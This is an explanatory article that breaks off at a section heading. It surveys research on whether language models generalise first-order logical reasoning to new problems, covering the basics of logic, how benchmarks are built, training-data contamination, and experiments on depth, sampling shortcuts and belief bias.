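# Can large language models apply first-order logic to problems outside their training data?

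## First-order logic and what makes a problem new to a model

First-order logic is a formal language for statements about objects, their properties and the relations between them. Mathematicians state axioms in it, and philosophers and computer scientists use it to make arguments precise enough for a machine to check. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that learn to produce text by training on very large collections of examples. Any logical ability they have comes from this training, not from rules of logic written in by their developers, so it is unclear how far that ability extends beyond the problems in the training data. Testing this requires a clear definition of a correct conclusion and of a new problem.

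### Names, predicates, connectives and quantifiers

Names, such as ana and ben, stand for particular objects. Predicates stand for properties, as in Musician(ben), or for relations, as in Teaches(ana, ben). Order matters in a relation, since Ana may teach Ben without Ben teaching Ana. Connectives build larger sentences from smaller ones: ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" (one or the other or both) and → for "if … then". Quantifiers express generality using variables such as x and y. ∀x means "for every object x", and ∃x means "there is at least one object x such that".

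Take three premises:

1. ∀x∀y((Teaches(x, y) ∧ Musician(y)) → Patient(x))
2. Teaches(ana, ben)
3. Musician(ben)

The first means that anyone who teaches a musician is patient. To get from here to the conclusion that Ana is patient takes four steps, each by a rule of the deductive system in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000):

4. ∀y((Teaches(ana, y) ∧ Musician(y)) → Patient(ana)), from line 1. What holds of everything holds of Ana, so "ana" can replace x.
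5. (Teaches(ana, ben) ∧ Musician(ben)) → Patient(ana), from line 4, with "ben" in place of y.
6. Teaches(ana, ben) ∧ Musician(ben), from lines 2 and 3. Two established sentences can be joined with "and".
7. Patient(ana), from lines 5 and 6. Given "if A then B" and A, one may conclude B, a rule with the traditional name modus ponens.

Every step is still valid if nonsense words replace the three predicates, because no step depends on what teaching, music or patience is.

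### Entailment and countermodels

A situation, in the technical sense, is a non-empty collection of objects (the domain) together with a meaning for each symbol: an object for every name, a set of objects for every property, and a set of ordered pairs for every two-place relation. Premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion is true in every situation in which the premises are all true. A derivation shows that a claimed entailment holds. To refute one, it is enough to find a single countermodel, which is a situation in which the premises are all true and the conclusion is false.

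If line 3 were missing, Patient(ana) would no longer follow. One countermodel has a domain of two people, Ana and Ben, in which Ana teaches Ben, nobody is a musician and nobody is patient. The general rule in line 1 is still true there because no one meets its condition.

A subtler case depends on the order of the quantifiers. If R(x, y) means "x admires y", then ∀x∃y R(x, y) means that everyone admires someone, while ∃y∀x R(x, y) means that there is a single person whom everyone admires. The second entails the first, but the first does not entail the second. One countermodel has the domain {0, 1} and the relation R = {(0,1), (1,0)}, so 0 and 1 admire each other. The premise is true because everyone admires someone, but the conclusion is false because neither 0 nor 1 admires itself, so neither is admired by everyone. Of the sixteen possible relations on a domain of two objects, the only other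 countermodel is {(0,0), (1,1)}, where each admires only itself.

Propositional logic, a simpler system, cannot express this. It has the connectives but treats each basic sentence as a single unit. The three premises about Ana would become three unrelated letters and the conclusion a fourth, with nothing to link them. First-order logic represents the parts of each sentence, so a proof can use the fact that "ben" in line 2 and "ben" in line 3 refer to the same individual. This also makes arguments much harder to check. A propositional argument with n letters has 2ⁿ combinations of true and false, and a program can go through them all. A first-order argument has infinitely many situations to consider, some with infinite domains.

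### Undecidability, and the fragments that avoid it

Kurt Gödel proved in 1930 that the rules of first-order logic are complete, meaning that whenever premises entail a conclusion, a derivation exists. A program that lists all possible derivations in order of length will therefore eventually find it. If the conclusion does not follow, the program may run forever, and searching for a finite countermodel does not always help. Consider three premises: nobody is taller than himself; if x is taller than y and y is taller than z, then x is taller than z; and for everyone there is someone taller. All three can be true together only if there are infinitely many people. The premises do not entail Patient(ana), but every countermodel that shows this is infinite.

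Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed independently in 1936 that validity in first-order logic is undecidable, meaning that no program can take an arbitrary first-order argument and always return the correct yes or no. According to *Satisfiability of the Two-Variable Fragment of First-Order Logic over Trees* (2013), this is so even for sentences that use only three variables. The result applies to language models of any size, because they are programs too. It applies equally to theorem provers (conventional programs that search for entailments by fixed rules), so it is not a weakness of language models in particular. The question of whether models can apply first-order logic therefore cannot sensibly mean whether they can settle every problem in it.

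Most tests therefore use only fragments, restricted parts of first-order logic in which a program can always reach an answer. Three of these fragments matter for the experiments on language models.

The smallest fragment allows properties but no relations. It can express "All musicians are patient" and the classical syllogisms, but not "Ana teaches Ben". Because k properties distinguish at most 2ᵏ kinds of object, if a countermodel exists, there is one with at most 2ᵏ objects, and a program can find it by checking every model up to that size.

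A second fragment allows relations but only two variables, which a sentence may reuse. It can express "every human saw a donkey that saw it", but not the premise about z in the example of the taller people, which needs three variables. As *The Finite Satisfiability Problem for Two-Variable, First-Order Logic with one Transitive Relation* (2017) recalls, any set of two-variable sentences that is true in some situation is true in a finite one. Adding just one relation that behaves like "taller than" destroys this property. The decision problem for two variables is decidable but complete for the complexity class NEXPTIME, so in the worst case the running time grows exponentially with the length of the sentences.

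The third fragment consists of facts and if-then rules, like the argument about Ana. Each rule derives one further fact from facts that already hold, with no "or" and no "there exists" in the conclusion. A program can apply the rules repeatedly until they produce nothing new. This process has to stop because, with n names, there are only n² possible facts about who teaches whom.

### Checking the answers and reading the scores

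Working inside such a fragment lets researchers produce thousands of test questions whose answers are certain. Premises entail a conclusion exactly when no situation makes both the premises and the *negation* of the conclusion true. To label the question about Ana, researchers give a theorem prover such as Z3 the premises and ¬Patient(ana), and it searches for a situation that makes them all true. The label is "follows" if no such situation exists and "does not follow" if the prover finds one, which is called a countermodel. Tests with three labels need a second run, with the conclusion in place of its negation, to separate conclusions that the premises contradict from those they leave open.

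*LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) tests models on questions in the two-variable fragment of first-order logic. To build each question, a program draws three to five premises that the Z3 solver has shown can all be true together. Contradictory premises entail everything, so they would make any answer right. The program then looks for a conclusion that follows from the premises and adds five that do not. These five use the same names and predicates as the correct one, so a model cannot pick the answer by shared vocabulary alone.

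Z3 certifies the formula, not the English sentence that the model reads, and the sentence may be ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "John is married, and Mary is single, or Joe is crazy", which has two readings with different truth conditions. Brackets in a formula rule out one of them. Generated tests avoid this ambiguity by using stiff, controlled English, which makes the labels reliable but the prose unnatural.

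A score also means little without the chance level, which is the score expected from guessing. The chance level is 50% on a yes-or-no test with equal numbers of each answer, and about 33% on a balanced test with three labels. If 70% of the correct answers are "yes", a model that always says yes scores 70%. The chance level also depends on the scoring rule. Rabern and colleagues give credit only for selecting exactly the right set from six candidate conclusions. Randomly selecting or rejecting each conclusion would succeed once in 64 tries, but picking a single conclusion at random would succeed about once in six when exactly one follows. Tasks that require building a countermodel have a chance level too. A random relation on {0, 1} refutes the inference about admiring one time in eight, though random guesses usually succeed far less often when a countermodel must satisfy several premises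 and predicates at once.

A score of 75% is halfway from guessing to perfect on a balanced yes-or-no test, and more than 60% of the way on a test with three balanced labels. With 300 questions, the margin of error on a score near 50% is between five and six percentage points either way, so 54% on a balanced yes-or-no test of that size is compatible with pure guessing.

### How a language model learns to answer

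A model is a network of simple computing units with adjustable connection strengths, or weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers set these weights. In pre-training, a language model processes billions or trillions of examples, mainly by predicting the next piece of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after the model's mistakes. These examples can include logic textbooks, solved exercises, puzzle forums and mathematical papers. In post-training, developers refine the model with smaller, more specific datasets and with reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises others. One form uses verifiable rewards, which the model earns by correctly answering problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming.

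A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, so an immediate answer leaves little room for a proof of twenty steps. Writing out the steps gives the model more computation and a place to keep partial results, much as lines 4 to 6 above prepare line 7. A reasoning model is a model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought before answering. Some models have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much reasoning they do. More reasoning is not always better, since the chains can be repetitive or irrelevant.

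Logic suits training with verifiable rewards very well, because a prover can mark the answers. In *On the logical skills of large language models*, Ibragimov, Jentzen and Kuckuck (2025) generate questions about set theory. They recommend such generators both for testing models, as a way to reduce problems with memorisation, and for training them. Both uses are legitimate, but together they make it harder to test a model on something new, since a developer may have trained it on the output of a very similar generator.

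Outsiders usually cannot find out what a model was trained on. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 leading developers on how much they disclose. The mean was 41 points out of 100, down 17 from the year before, and companies tended to do poorly on questions about how they acquire their data and what it contains. Models with downloadable weights are only a partial exception. DeepSeek and Alibaba both release weights, but they scored 32 and 26. Researchers can use the weights to run a model, but they cannot see the training data in them.

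### What "new" can mean

Machine learning researchers usually distinguish between test problems from the same distribution as the training data and out-of-distribution problems, which differ from that data in some systematic way. This distinction is too coarse for logic, because the problem about Ana can become new in at least six ways, and each leaves a model something different to rely on.

| What is new | Example | What may still be familiar |
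|---|---|---|
| The instance | Cara teaches Dev, and Dev is a musician | The whole pattern of the argument |
| The wording | "Any rath that galumphed over a tove is mimsy" | The logical form under the words |
| The facts | "All musicians are fish. Ben is a musician." | The form, while knowledge of the world pulls towards a wrong answer |
| The combination of rules | A proof by contradiction inside a proof by cases | Each rule by itself |
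| The depth or size | Patience triggers another rule, and so on for forty steps | Each single step |
| The question | A conjecture that no one has settled | Methods and partial results in the literature |

*Bridging Reasoning to Learning* (Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) separates some of these more finely. Language researchers already use "systematicity" for success with new combinations of known parts, and "productivity" for success with sequences longer than any in training. The paper adds a third idea, problems whose shortest solution is more complex than that of any training example. A longer problem isn't necessarily more complex. If a thousand sentences about other people are added to the premises about Ana, the problem becomes long, but the proof still has four steps. A five-line puzzle may need a proof of forty steps. Tests that report only the number of premises can therefore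 confuse length with complexity.

Samiei and colleagues also argue that more training data can never fully solve the problem of complexity, because someone can always devise a test harder than everything in the data. This is right about unlimited generalisation, but it matters less in practice. If nobody needs proofs of more than fifty steps, a developer can train on proofs of fifty steps, and the model will do well without generalising to longer proofs at all. That may be enough for someone who wants a reliable tool, but it leaves open whether the model can generalise.

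Only an unsolved problem is certain to have no answer in the training data, so a model's solving one is very strong evidence against plain recall. It is weaker evidence of the other kinds of novelty, because the proof may combine well-known techniques in a way no one had tried.

### Contamination, and what a fresh instance rules out

Contamination is the presence of test problems or their answers in a model's training data. It is easiest to study in the few models whose developers publish that data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the data of one such model, Olmo 3. They found at least 49.5% of the questions in ZebraLogic, a test made of logic-grid puzzles, word for word in its reinforcement learning data. This could be discovered only because Olmo 3's developers had published the data. The developers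 had reported the model's score on ZebraLogic and have since corrected the error. They had also filtered for duplicates, as most developers do, and probably searched more thoroughly than many.

Exact copies of test questions are the simpler problem. A training example can also look different from a test question but share its logical core, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. Spiesberger and colleagues call these semantic duplicates. Every question in one well-known set of short programming exercises had at least one semantic duplicate in the training data. Developers' filters mainly match strings of text, and no single method removed more than 6.5% of the semantic duplicates that the study had confirmed.

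A model cannot have stored the answer to a newly generated question from either kind of duplicate, but it may still have practised questions of the same type. Spiesberger and colleagues measured how much such practice can help. They trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about short stories, and then tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the questions it had not practised rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, whether the duplicates were exact or reworded. With a smaller and more realistic amount of practice, four duplicates of each practised question per 10,000 training examples, three different models still scored about 10 to 11 points higher than versions trained without the duplicates.

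It is unclear whether the models became better at reasoning or only better at MuSR. Olmo 3 stayed at about 28% on a related test of detective stories, which suggests the improvement was limited to MuSR, but guessing would have scored about 24%, so that test was too hard to show much improvement. The effect also varies by type of problem. Practice on exact copies of half the ZebraLogic puzzles raised accuracy on the other half from 37% to 43%, while practice on reworded puzzles brought no gain and in one version a clear loss. However, many of the "unseen" puzzles were already in the model's earlier training data, which compromises the experiment. With the programming exercises, practice on reworded versions also raised the score on a different programming test from 55% to 67%, so what a model learns from near-copies sometimes carries over to other tests.

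A researcher testing a commercial model can guarantee that a problem instance is new and, by using invented words, make its wording very probably new too. Only the developer can know whether a forty-step proof is deeper than anything in the training data, or whether a combination of rules is new to the model. To establish either from outside, researchers have to choose the training examples themselves.

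## Generalising beyond a known set of examples

Researchers who build their own training set can hold back particular kinds of proof for the test. Most of these experiments use small models, because training is expensive. They are also mostly limited to facts and if-then rules, which are only a fragment of first-order logic.

### From shallow proofs to deeper ones

This line of work began with RuleTaker, a family of models that Clark, Tafjord and Richardson described in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (2020). (The transformer is the type of network behind nearly all current language models.) For each problem, a program generated up to 16 facts and 9 rules in logical notation and applied the rules until nothing new followed. It then used templates to turn everything into simple English. In one problem, Bob is big, big people are rough and all rough people are green, and the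 question is whether Bob is green. The answer takes two rule applications, so its depth is 2. The four-line derivation about Ana applies one rule, so its depth is only 1.

RuleTaker's logic is narrower than first-order logic. Some problems use relations, as in "The cat chases the dog", but a rule has at most one variable, so it cannot express that anyone who teaches a musician is patient. The labels also use the closed-world assumption, which treats every statement that does not follow as false. If nothing shows that Bob is kind, "Bob is not kind" counts as true, whereas in first-order logic neither statement would follow.

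Clark and colleagues trained copies of RoBERTa, an early language model that here returned only "true" or "false", on questions up to a maximum depth of 0, 1, 2 or 3, then tested each copy on questions up to depth 5. The copy trained to depth 3 scored 98.8% at depth 4 and 97.6% at depth 5. The copy trained to depth 2 scored 71.1% at depth 3 and 37.2% at depth 5. The copy trained only at depth 0, which requires no inference, scored 11.2% at depth 5, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Most of the deep questions have the answer "true", and this copy had learned to answer "false" unless the text stated the claim outright.

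Another test by Clark and colleagues is evidence against the model having learned a general procedure from deeper examples, although that could explain the jump from 37% to 98% with one more level of practice. They took true statements that the model had judged correctly and deleted a sentence that every proof needed, so that the right answer became "false". The model changed its answer in 81% of about 20,500 cases. In the rest it still called the statement true, a mistake that no theorem prover would make. Deeper training also did not always help on unfamiliar material. On the most complex of four hand-written sets of rules about electrical circuits, the model trained to depth 5 scored 76.7%, while the one trained to depth 1 scored 97.5%. Nearly all the errors came from one kind of question that was very rare in the training data.

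Later the same year, Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, trained T5, a model with 11 billion parameters, to give the proof as well as the answer. One version wrote the answer and then the whole proof. The other wrote a single conclusion that followed from the text by one rule. A program added this conclusion to the text and ran the model again, until the model output that nothing more followed. The program then checked whether the statement in question was among the conclusions.

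Both versions were trained on proofs no deeper than 3. At depth 5, the whole-proof version gave the right answer 72.9% of the time and a correct proof 27.4% of the time, while the step-by-step version reached 98.9% and 87.8%. The whole-proof version produced 89.3% of these proofs correctly when it was trained to depth 5, so it could learn them but did not generalise to them reliably from shallower proofs. Answer accuracy also overstated how well it performed. On a variant of the test that allowed "unknown" as an answer, the whole-proof version trained to depth 3 got 93.7% of answers right at depth 5 but only 35.1% of proofs.

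The step-by-step version handled deeper problems because each call to the model only had to solve a one-step problem, and the surrounding program repeated the calls. This is reliable but wasteful, since the program derives everything it can before it uses the question. With a chain of thought, the model itself has to choose each step and when to stop.

### One set of problems, two ways of drawing from it

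RuleTaker's near-perfect scores persuaded some researchers that transformers could learn to deduce. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested this more strictly in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, using even simpler problems. Every problem is about one person, Alice, and uses between 5 and 30 adjectives from a list of 150. It gives facts ("Alice is happy") and rules with one to three conditions ("If smart and cautious, sad"), and asks whether one more adjective follows. The adjectives' meanings don't affect the answer. Because there is only one person, the problems don't need quantifiers, so this is really propositional logic. The reasoning depth is never more than 6.

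The model was BERT, a close relative of RoBERTa with 12 layers. Zhang and colleagues first proved that a BERT with *n* layers can solve every such problem up to depth *n* − 2, given the right weights. In their construction, the first layer sorts the text into facts and rules, and each later layer applies every rule once to the facts established so far. They built this network, and it made no errors up to depth 10. So if BERT fails after training, the cause is the weights that training finds, because the network is large enough for the task.

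They then needed a way to draw training problems. Drawing uniformly from all possible problems is useless, because more than 99.99% of them have 30 adjectives and 120 rules. So they wrote two samplers:

- The rules-first sampler picks the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules, fills them in at random, and then works out which adjectives follow.
- The labels-first sampler decides at random which adjectives are true of Alice, and then generates facts and rules that agree with those decisions.

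Either sampler can produce any problem, and the correct way to solve it is the same whichever one does. A model that had learned to deduce would therefore do about equally well on problems from both. The table shows the percentage accuracy of trained BERT models.

| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
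| Rules-first | Labels-first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Labels-first | Labels-first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Labels-first | Rules-first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| Both | Modified labels-first | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

Each model was nearly perfect on data from the sampler it was trained on and much worse on data from the other. In the fourth row, the model did better at depth 6 than at depth 2, which would be strange if it were working through a proof. A model trained on both samplers did well on both, but its accuracy at depth 6 dropped to 55.2% when Zhang and colleagues adjusted the labels-first sampler so that conclusions tended to have more alternative proofs.

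### How the number of rules can stand in for a proof

Adding a rule to a problem never removes a conclusion, so the more rules a problem has, the more likely it is that any given adjective follows. The answer was "true" for 49.9% of rules-first problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. A model can therefore beat guessing by estimating the number of rules without applying any of them. Zhang and colleagues call such a cue a statistical feature. Labels-first problems have the same feature, but the relationship between the number of rules and the answer is different, so a model that has learned the relationship from one sampler makes mistakes on problems from the other.

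To check that BERT used the number of rules as a cue, they rebalanced the rules-first problems so that half the answers were "true" for each number of rules up to 80. On the rebalanced problems, the accuracy of the model trained on the original problems fell from 95.5% to 88.3% at depth 6. A model trained on the rebalanced problems did better on labels-first problems at that depth, scoring 68.1% instead of 57.3%. So BERT had used the cue, and removing it helped, but 68.1% is still far below the accuracy that correct deduction would give.

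Removing every such cue is much harder. Suppose a share *p* of the problems with some feature have the answer "true", and *p* is more than half. Balancing them means discarding "true" problems until there are as many "false" ones, which keeps 2(1 − *p*) of the total. For rules-first problems with exactly 15 facts, *p* is 0.908, so the sampler has to generate about 5.5 times as many problems as it keeps. If the rules also have a certain average length, *p* rises to 0.975 and the factor to 20. If there are also exactly 58 rules, *p* is 0.991 and the factor is 55.6. Features can be combined endlessly, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all the cues is infeasible.

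They also conclude that BERT "has not learned to reason", and expect the same of other neural models. The experiment shows that a high score on problems generated the same way as the training data is poor evidence of deduction. The wider conclusion is less secure, partly because the rules-first model scored 96.0% on labels-first problems at depth 3. That score is hard to explain by counting rules, so the model may have learned a partly correct procedure that works for short proofs. BERT also had to answer without a chain of thought.

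### Weakening the shortcuts

Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, used the same samplers to study a small transformer with 8 layers and about 2 million weights. They trained it from scratch on rules-first problems up to depth 6 and tested it up to depth 12. Some versions answered immediately (the "implicit" reasoning of the title), while others first wrote out each fact they derived.

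They made three changes to the usual training. First, they paired problems with near-copies that had the opposite answer but almost the same numbers of facts and rules. To make a provable problem unprovable, for example, a program deleted rules that the proof needed and added useless ones with the same conclusions. On the combined data, the correlation between the number of rules and the answer fell from 0.28 to 0.02. Second, they let the model look at the whole problem at once instead of from left to right. Third, they trained the same model to give both immediate answers and written derivations. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with and without the three changes.

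| Version | Rules-first, depth 0–6 | Rules-first, depth 7–12 | Labels-first, depth 0–6 | Labels-first, depth 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer, ordinary training | 87.9 | 77.1 | 56.8 | 48.2 |
| Immediate answer, all three changes | 98.4 | 72.9 | 85.7 | 62.7 |
| Written steps, ordinary training | 95.4 | 77.5 | 81.1 | 64.9 |
| Written steps, all three changes | 99.9 | 96.8 | 97.4 | 87.1 |

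With ordinary training, the model that answered immediately did little better than guessing on the unfamiliar sampler, much like BERT on its deepest problems. The three changes added 29 points, so the failure that Zhang and colleagues found is not inevitable. But on labels-first problems deeper than those in training, immediate answers were right only 62.7% of the time, compared with 87.1% when the model wrote out its steps. Even with written steps, the last version in the table scored 60.8% on labels-first problems when problems could be both deeper than 6 and up to twice as large as in training.

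An ordinary model can depend heavily on shortcuts. When Vompa and Tammet added the near-copies but made neither of the other changes, the accuracy of immediate answers on the *familiar* sampler dropped from 87.9% to 55.7%. Without the cues, the model learned almost nothing to replace them. When the model could process the whole problem at once, accuracy dropped only from 89.2% to 83.3%, so processing the problem this way made the real procedure easier to learn.

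Immediate answers may fail beyond a certain depth because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. If each layer applies the rules once, a proof of depth 6 needs about six layers. Rules with a single condition allow a faster method. Given A → B, B → C, C → D and D → E, one layer can merge neighbouring rules into A → C and C → E, and the next can merge those into A → E, so two layers cover four steps. Rules with several conditions produce too many merged rules for this to be practical. The accuracies fit this explanation. At depth 6, a version with four layers scored 92% when all rules had one condition and 60% when all had three. Extra layers helped, and with 128 of them immediate answers matched written steps up to depth 6, but not beyond.

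These results concern logic alone, because the model did not have to interpret English sentences. Its input was only a string of symbols, each tagged as a fact, a condition or a conclusion.

### Valid steps in the wrong direction

Writing out steps helps only if they lead towards the answer. In *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, Saparov and He (2022) studied the steps themselves. They prompted several versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, with eight solved problems followed by a new one, rather than training a model. Their generator, PrOntoQA, built the problems from chains of rules such as "Every cat is a carnivore", usually with invented nouns like "wumpus" in place of the real ones. The sentences are so regular that a program could translate each step the model wrote back into logic and check it.

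In one of Saparov and He's examples, the goal is to prove that Fae, a cat, is not herbivorous. The premises state that cats are carnivores, that carnivores are not herbivorous and that carnivores are mammals. From "Fae is a carnivore", a model can validly infer either "Fae is not herbivorous", which completes the proof, or "Fae is a mammal", which leads away from the goal. They call the second kind of step misleading.

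Only the newest version, the InstructGPT model text-davinci-002, did better than chance. On five-step problems with invented nouns, 93.2% of its steps were valid under the rule that the examples demonstrated. But when the premises appeared in the opposite order to the proof, its accuracy on these problems fell to chance. In most of the failed proofs, the model first left the correct path by taking a misleading step, and the longer it stayed off the path, the less likely it was to return. Adding examples of systematic search to the prompt, including wrong turns and recoveries, did not change this pattern. With real nouns and true premises, the model did much better and its accuracy did not fall between three steps and five, apparently because it could use what it already knew to skip steps.

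The examples in the prompt had the same length and form as the test problem, so the model failed on new instances of a type it had just seen demonstrated. The result covers one rule of inference, proofs of at most five steps and a model from 2022. A model can apply a rule correctly nearly every time and still lack a good way of deciding which rule to apply, and this distinction, which the paper introduced, has lasted better than its scores. ProofWriter's outer program had avoided having to choose by deriving everything.

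### Leaving out the shortest inferences

Experiments on depth usually train models on short problems and test them on longer ones. Vargas Guzmán, Szymanik and Malicki (2025) also tried the reverse in *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning*. They fine-tuned two pre-trained models, a small version of T5 and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, on syllogisms that can have long chains of premises ("all a are b, all b are c …"). Fine-tuning is further training on a narrow set of examples. Each full training set had about a million examples, of which GPT-4o-mini needed a quarter.

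For each problem, the model received about 40 statements, written with invented words, and a conclusion that followed from them. In one task, it had to pick out exactly the premises needed to prove the conclusion. In the other, it had to supply the key step in a proof by contradiction. Suppose that some artists are not dentists, all artists are bakers and all cooks are dentists. To prove that some bakers are not cooks, we assume that all bakers are cooks. Then all artists are dentists, which contradicts the first premise. The model had to supply the statement "all artists are dentists".

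For each type of syllogism, Vargas Guzmán and colleagues removed either the five longest or the five shortest chain lengths from the training data, then tested GPT-4o-mini and T5 on the missing lengths. Removing the longest made little difference. GPT-4o-mini picked the right premises for long syllogisms 82% of the time, compared with 83% after training on all lengths, and neither model lost more than five percentage points on either task. Removing the shortest lowered accuracy much more. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy at picking premises for short syllogisms fell from 98% to 76%, and T5's accuracy on the contradiction task fell from 99% to 67%. For short syllogisms of the type about bakers and cooks, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy at picking premises fell from 91% to 20%.

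The study's interpretation is that the models can extend a pattern but do not grasp the simpler inferences inside it. Part of the loss, however, occurs because models that have only seen long lists of premises tend to produce long lists, and a list with unneeded premises counts as wrong even though the conclusion follows from it. Accepting such lists would recover 9 of the 22 points that GPT-4o-mini lost, but only 2 points for T5. GPT-4o-mini's other errors on the short syllogisms are harder to excuse, because in more than two-thirds of them the listed premises included statements that were not among the 40. Long chains were difficult even for models trained on them, with accuracies between 76% and 88%.

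GPT-4o-mini had almost certainly seen short textbook syllogisms before the fine-tuning, so lack of exposure cannot explain why it failed on them. Extensive fine-tuning on a narrow range of problems seems to have shaped its answers more than anything it had learned earlier.

### From small trained models to frontier models

None of these experiments used a 2026 frontier model (one of the most capable now available), and the logic exercises that researchers controlled would be a tiny part of such a model's training. Earlier training mattered even in 2020. When Clark and colleagues consistently replaced each word in their problems with a random one, keeping the logic the same, RoBERTa's accuracy after training fell from 99.3% to 83.3%, because it had been relying on the English it learned in pre-training. For RoBERTa, BERT, T5 and GPT-4o-mini, we can say precisely that test problems were outside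 the logic exercises, but not that they were outside all the training data. Of the models described here, only Vompa and Tammet's had no earlier training.

The limit on immediate answers is the finding most likely to carry over to other models, because it follows from the structure of a transformer. Vompa and Tammet also tested open-weight models with about 30 billion parameters, without further training, on rules-first and labels-first problems up to depth 6. When the models had to answer at once, their accuracy on labels-first problems fell to chance from depth 2 onwards. Alibaba's Qwen 3 stayed above 90% on both kinds of problem when it could write out its steps, though at least one other model of similar size still did poorly. A frontier model has more layers and may manage a few more steps in a single pass, but the number of layers is still fixed.

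Statistical shortcuts, by contrast, come from the way a model has learned. BERT saw hundreds of thousands of labelled problems from one sampler, enough to learn how often problems with 80 rules have the answer "true". A model given a problem in a prompt with one worked example has no such statistics to learn from. Qwen 3's scores are therefore good evidence against the prediction that neural models will fail whenever the sampler changes. They are weaker evidence that Qwen 3 can work out a method, because the prompt described the method, which was to start from the known facts, apply any rule whose conditions all hold, and repeat. It is also unclear whether this type of problem was new to Qwen 3, since the code for both samplers has been public since 2022.

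Post-training could also reintroduce shortcuts. Rewarding correct final answers on problems from a single generator encourages them, as BERT's training did. Training on generated problems does not have to lead to shortcuts, though. *LogiNumSynth* (2025) describes a generator of problems that combine logic with arithmetic.

*LogiNumSynth* fine-tuned two small models on problems from its generator and then tested them on other benchmarks. Qwen 3-1.7B gained 10.2 points on FOLIO, a test of first-order reasoning. Because people wrote FOLIO's problems by hand, learning patterns specific to the generator could hardly have helped. But some of the gain may come from practice in following instructions and setting out an answer, which small models often do badly.

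Outsiders can repeat parts of this work on commercial models. They can switch samplers, or delete a premise that every proof needs and check whether the answer changes. They can also fine-tune some of these models, as Vargas Guzmán and colleagues did with GPT-4o-mini for about $3,100, but they cannot remove anything from the pre-training data. Only a developer could train a frontier model on data with no proofs by contradiction, and even a developer would have difficulty finding every such proof in trillions of words of text.

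## The same logic with new words or changed facts

Outsiders can also test a model by changing the words of a question and keeping its logic. The argument about Ana stays valid even if its premises are false or are about toves and borogoves. A model that works from the logical form should give the same answer to every version. If it does worse on one version, something other than the form is affecting its answers, such as its knowledge of the world or its memory of a similar problem.

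Researchers compare a model's answers to the two versions of each question, because average scores can hide changes. For example, a model that gets 80 out of 100 questions right in each wording may have failed the same 20 both times, or a different 20 each time, in which case it got only 60 right in both. Some disagreement is noise, since most models choose their words partly at random and may answer the same question differently on a second try.

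### Conclusions that people already believe

People do not pass this test themselves. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) gives this example: all students read, and some readers write essays, so some students write essays. The argument sounds reasonable but is invalid. In one countermodel, the only student reads but writes nothing, and a retired judge reads and writes essays. If "are professors" replaces "write essays", the form stays the same, but people are much less likely to accept the argument, because they doubt that any students are professors. Psychologists call this belief bias. In an early experiment the paper cites, participants accepted invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions 90% of the time.

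Lampinen and colleagues wrote new syllogisms, which no model could have seen, to test whether language models have the same bias. They gave them to people and to five models: DeepMind's Chinchilla, three versions of Google's PaLM 2, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. People and all five models were more accurate when the believable answer was also the correct one. Their main mistake was to call an argument valid because its conclusion was true. When the conclusion was unbelievable, the answers of people and most of the models depended more on the logic, but those of Chinchilla and the smaller PaLM 2 depended largely on content whether or not the conclusion was believable. Even among syllogisms with equally believable conclusions, the ones that people found hard tended to be hard for the models too.

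The bias depended on the difficulty of the task. In an easier task, people and models had to complete sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…" with either "seas are bigger than puddles" or "seas are smaller than puddles". Both did well, and the content had no significant effect on accuracy.

A harder task was the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Participants must choose which two cards to turn over to check this. The correct choice is D and 7, because only a card with a D and without a 3 can break the rule. Most people choose D and 3. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". In the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, people did no better overall than the one in six expected from picking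 two cards at random. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance, but only on realistic rules. The models were generally more accurate than the people. They also did better with realistic rules, although for two of the five models this difference was only marginally significant.

Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for the bias. The models may have copied human mistakes from their training text, or expecting believable conclusions may help them predict the next word, since most text describes believable things. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations. The models also answered without a chain of thought, because the researchers scored them by the probability they gave to each possible answer. Solved examples in the prompt raised accuracy a little but did not remove the bias. According to *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*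 (2025), later studies found the same preference for plausible conclusions when models choose among several options, and across a range of inference rules from propositional logic.

### Premises that contradict common knowledge

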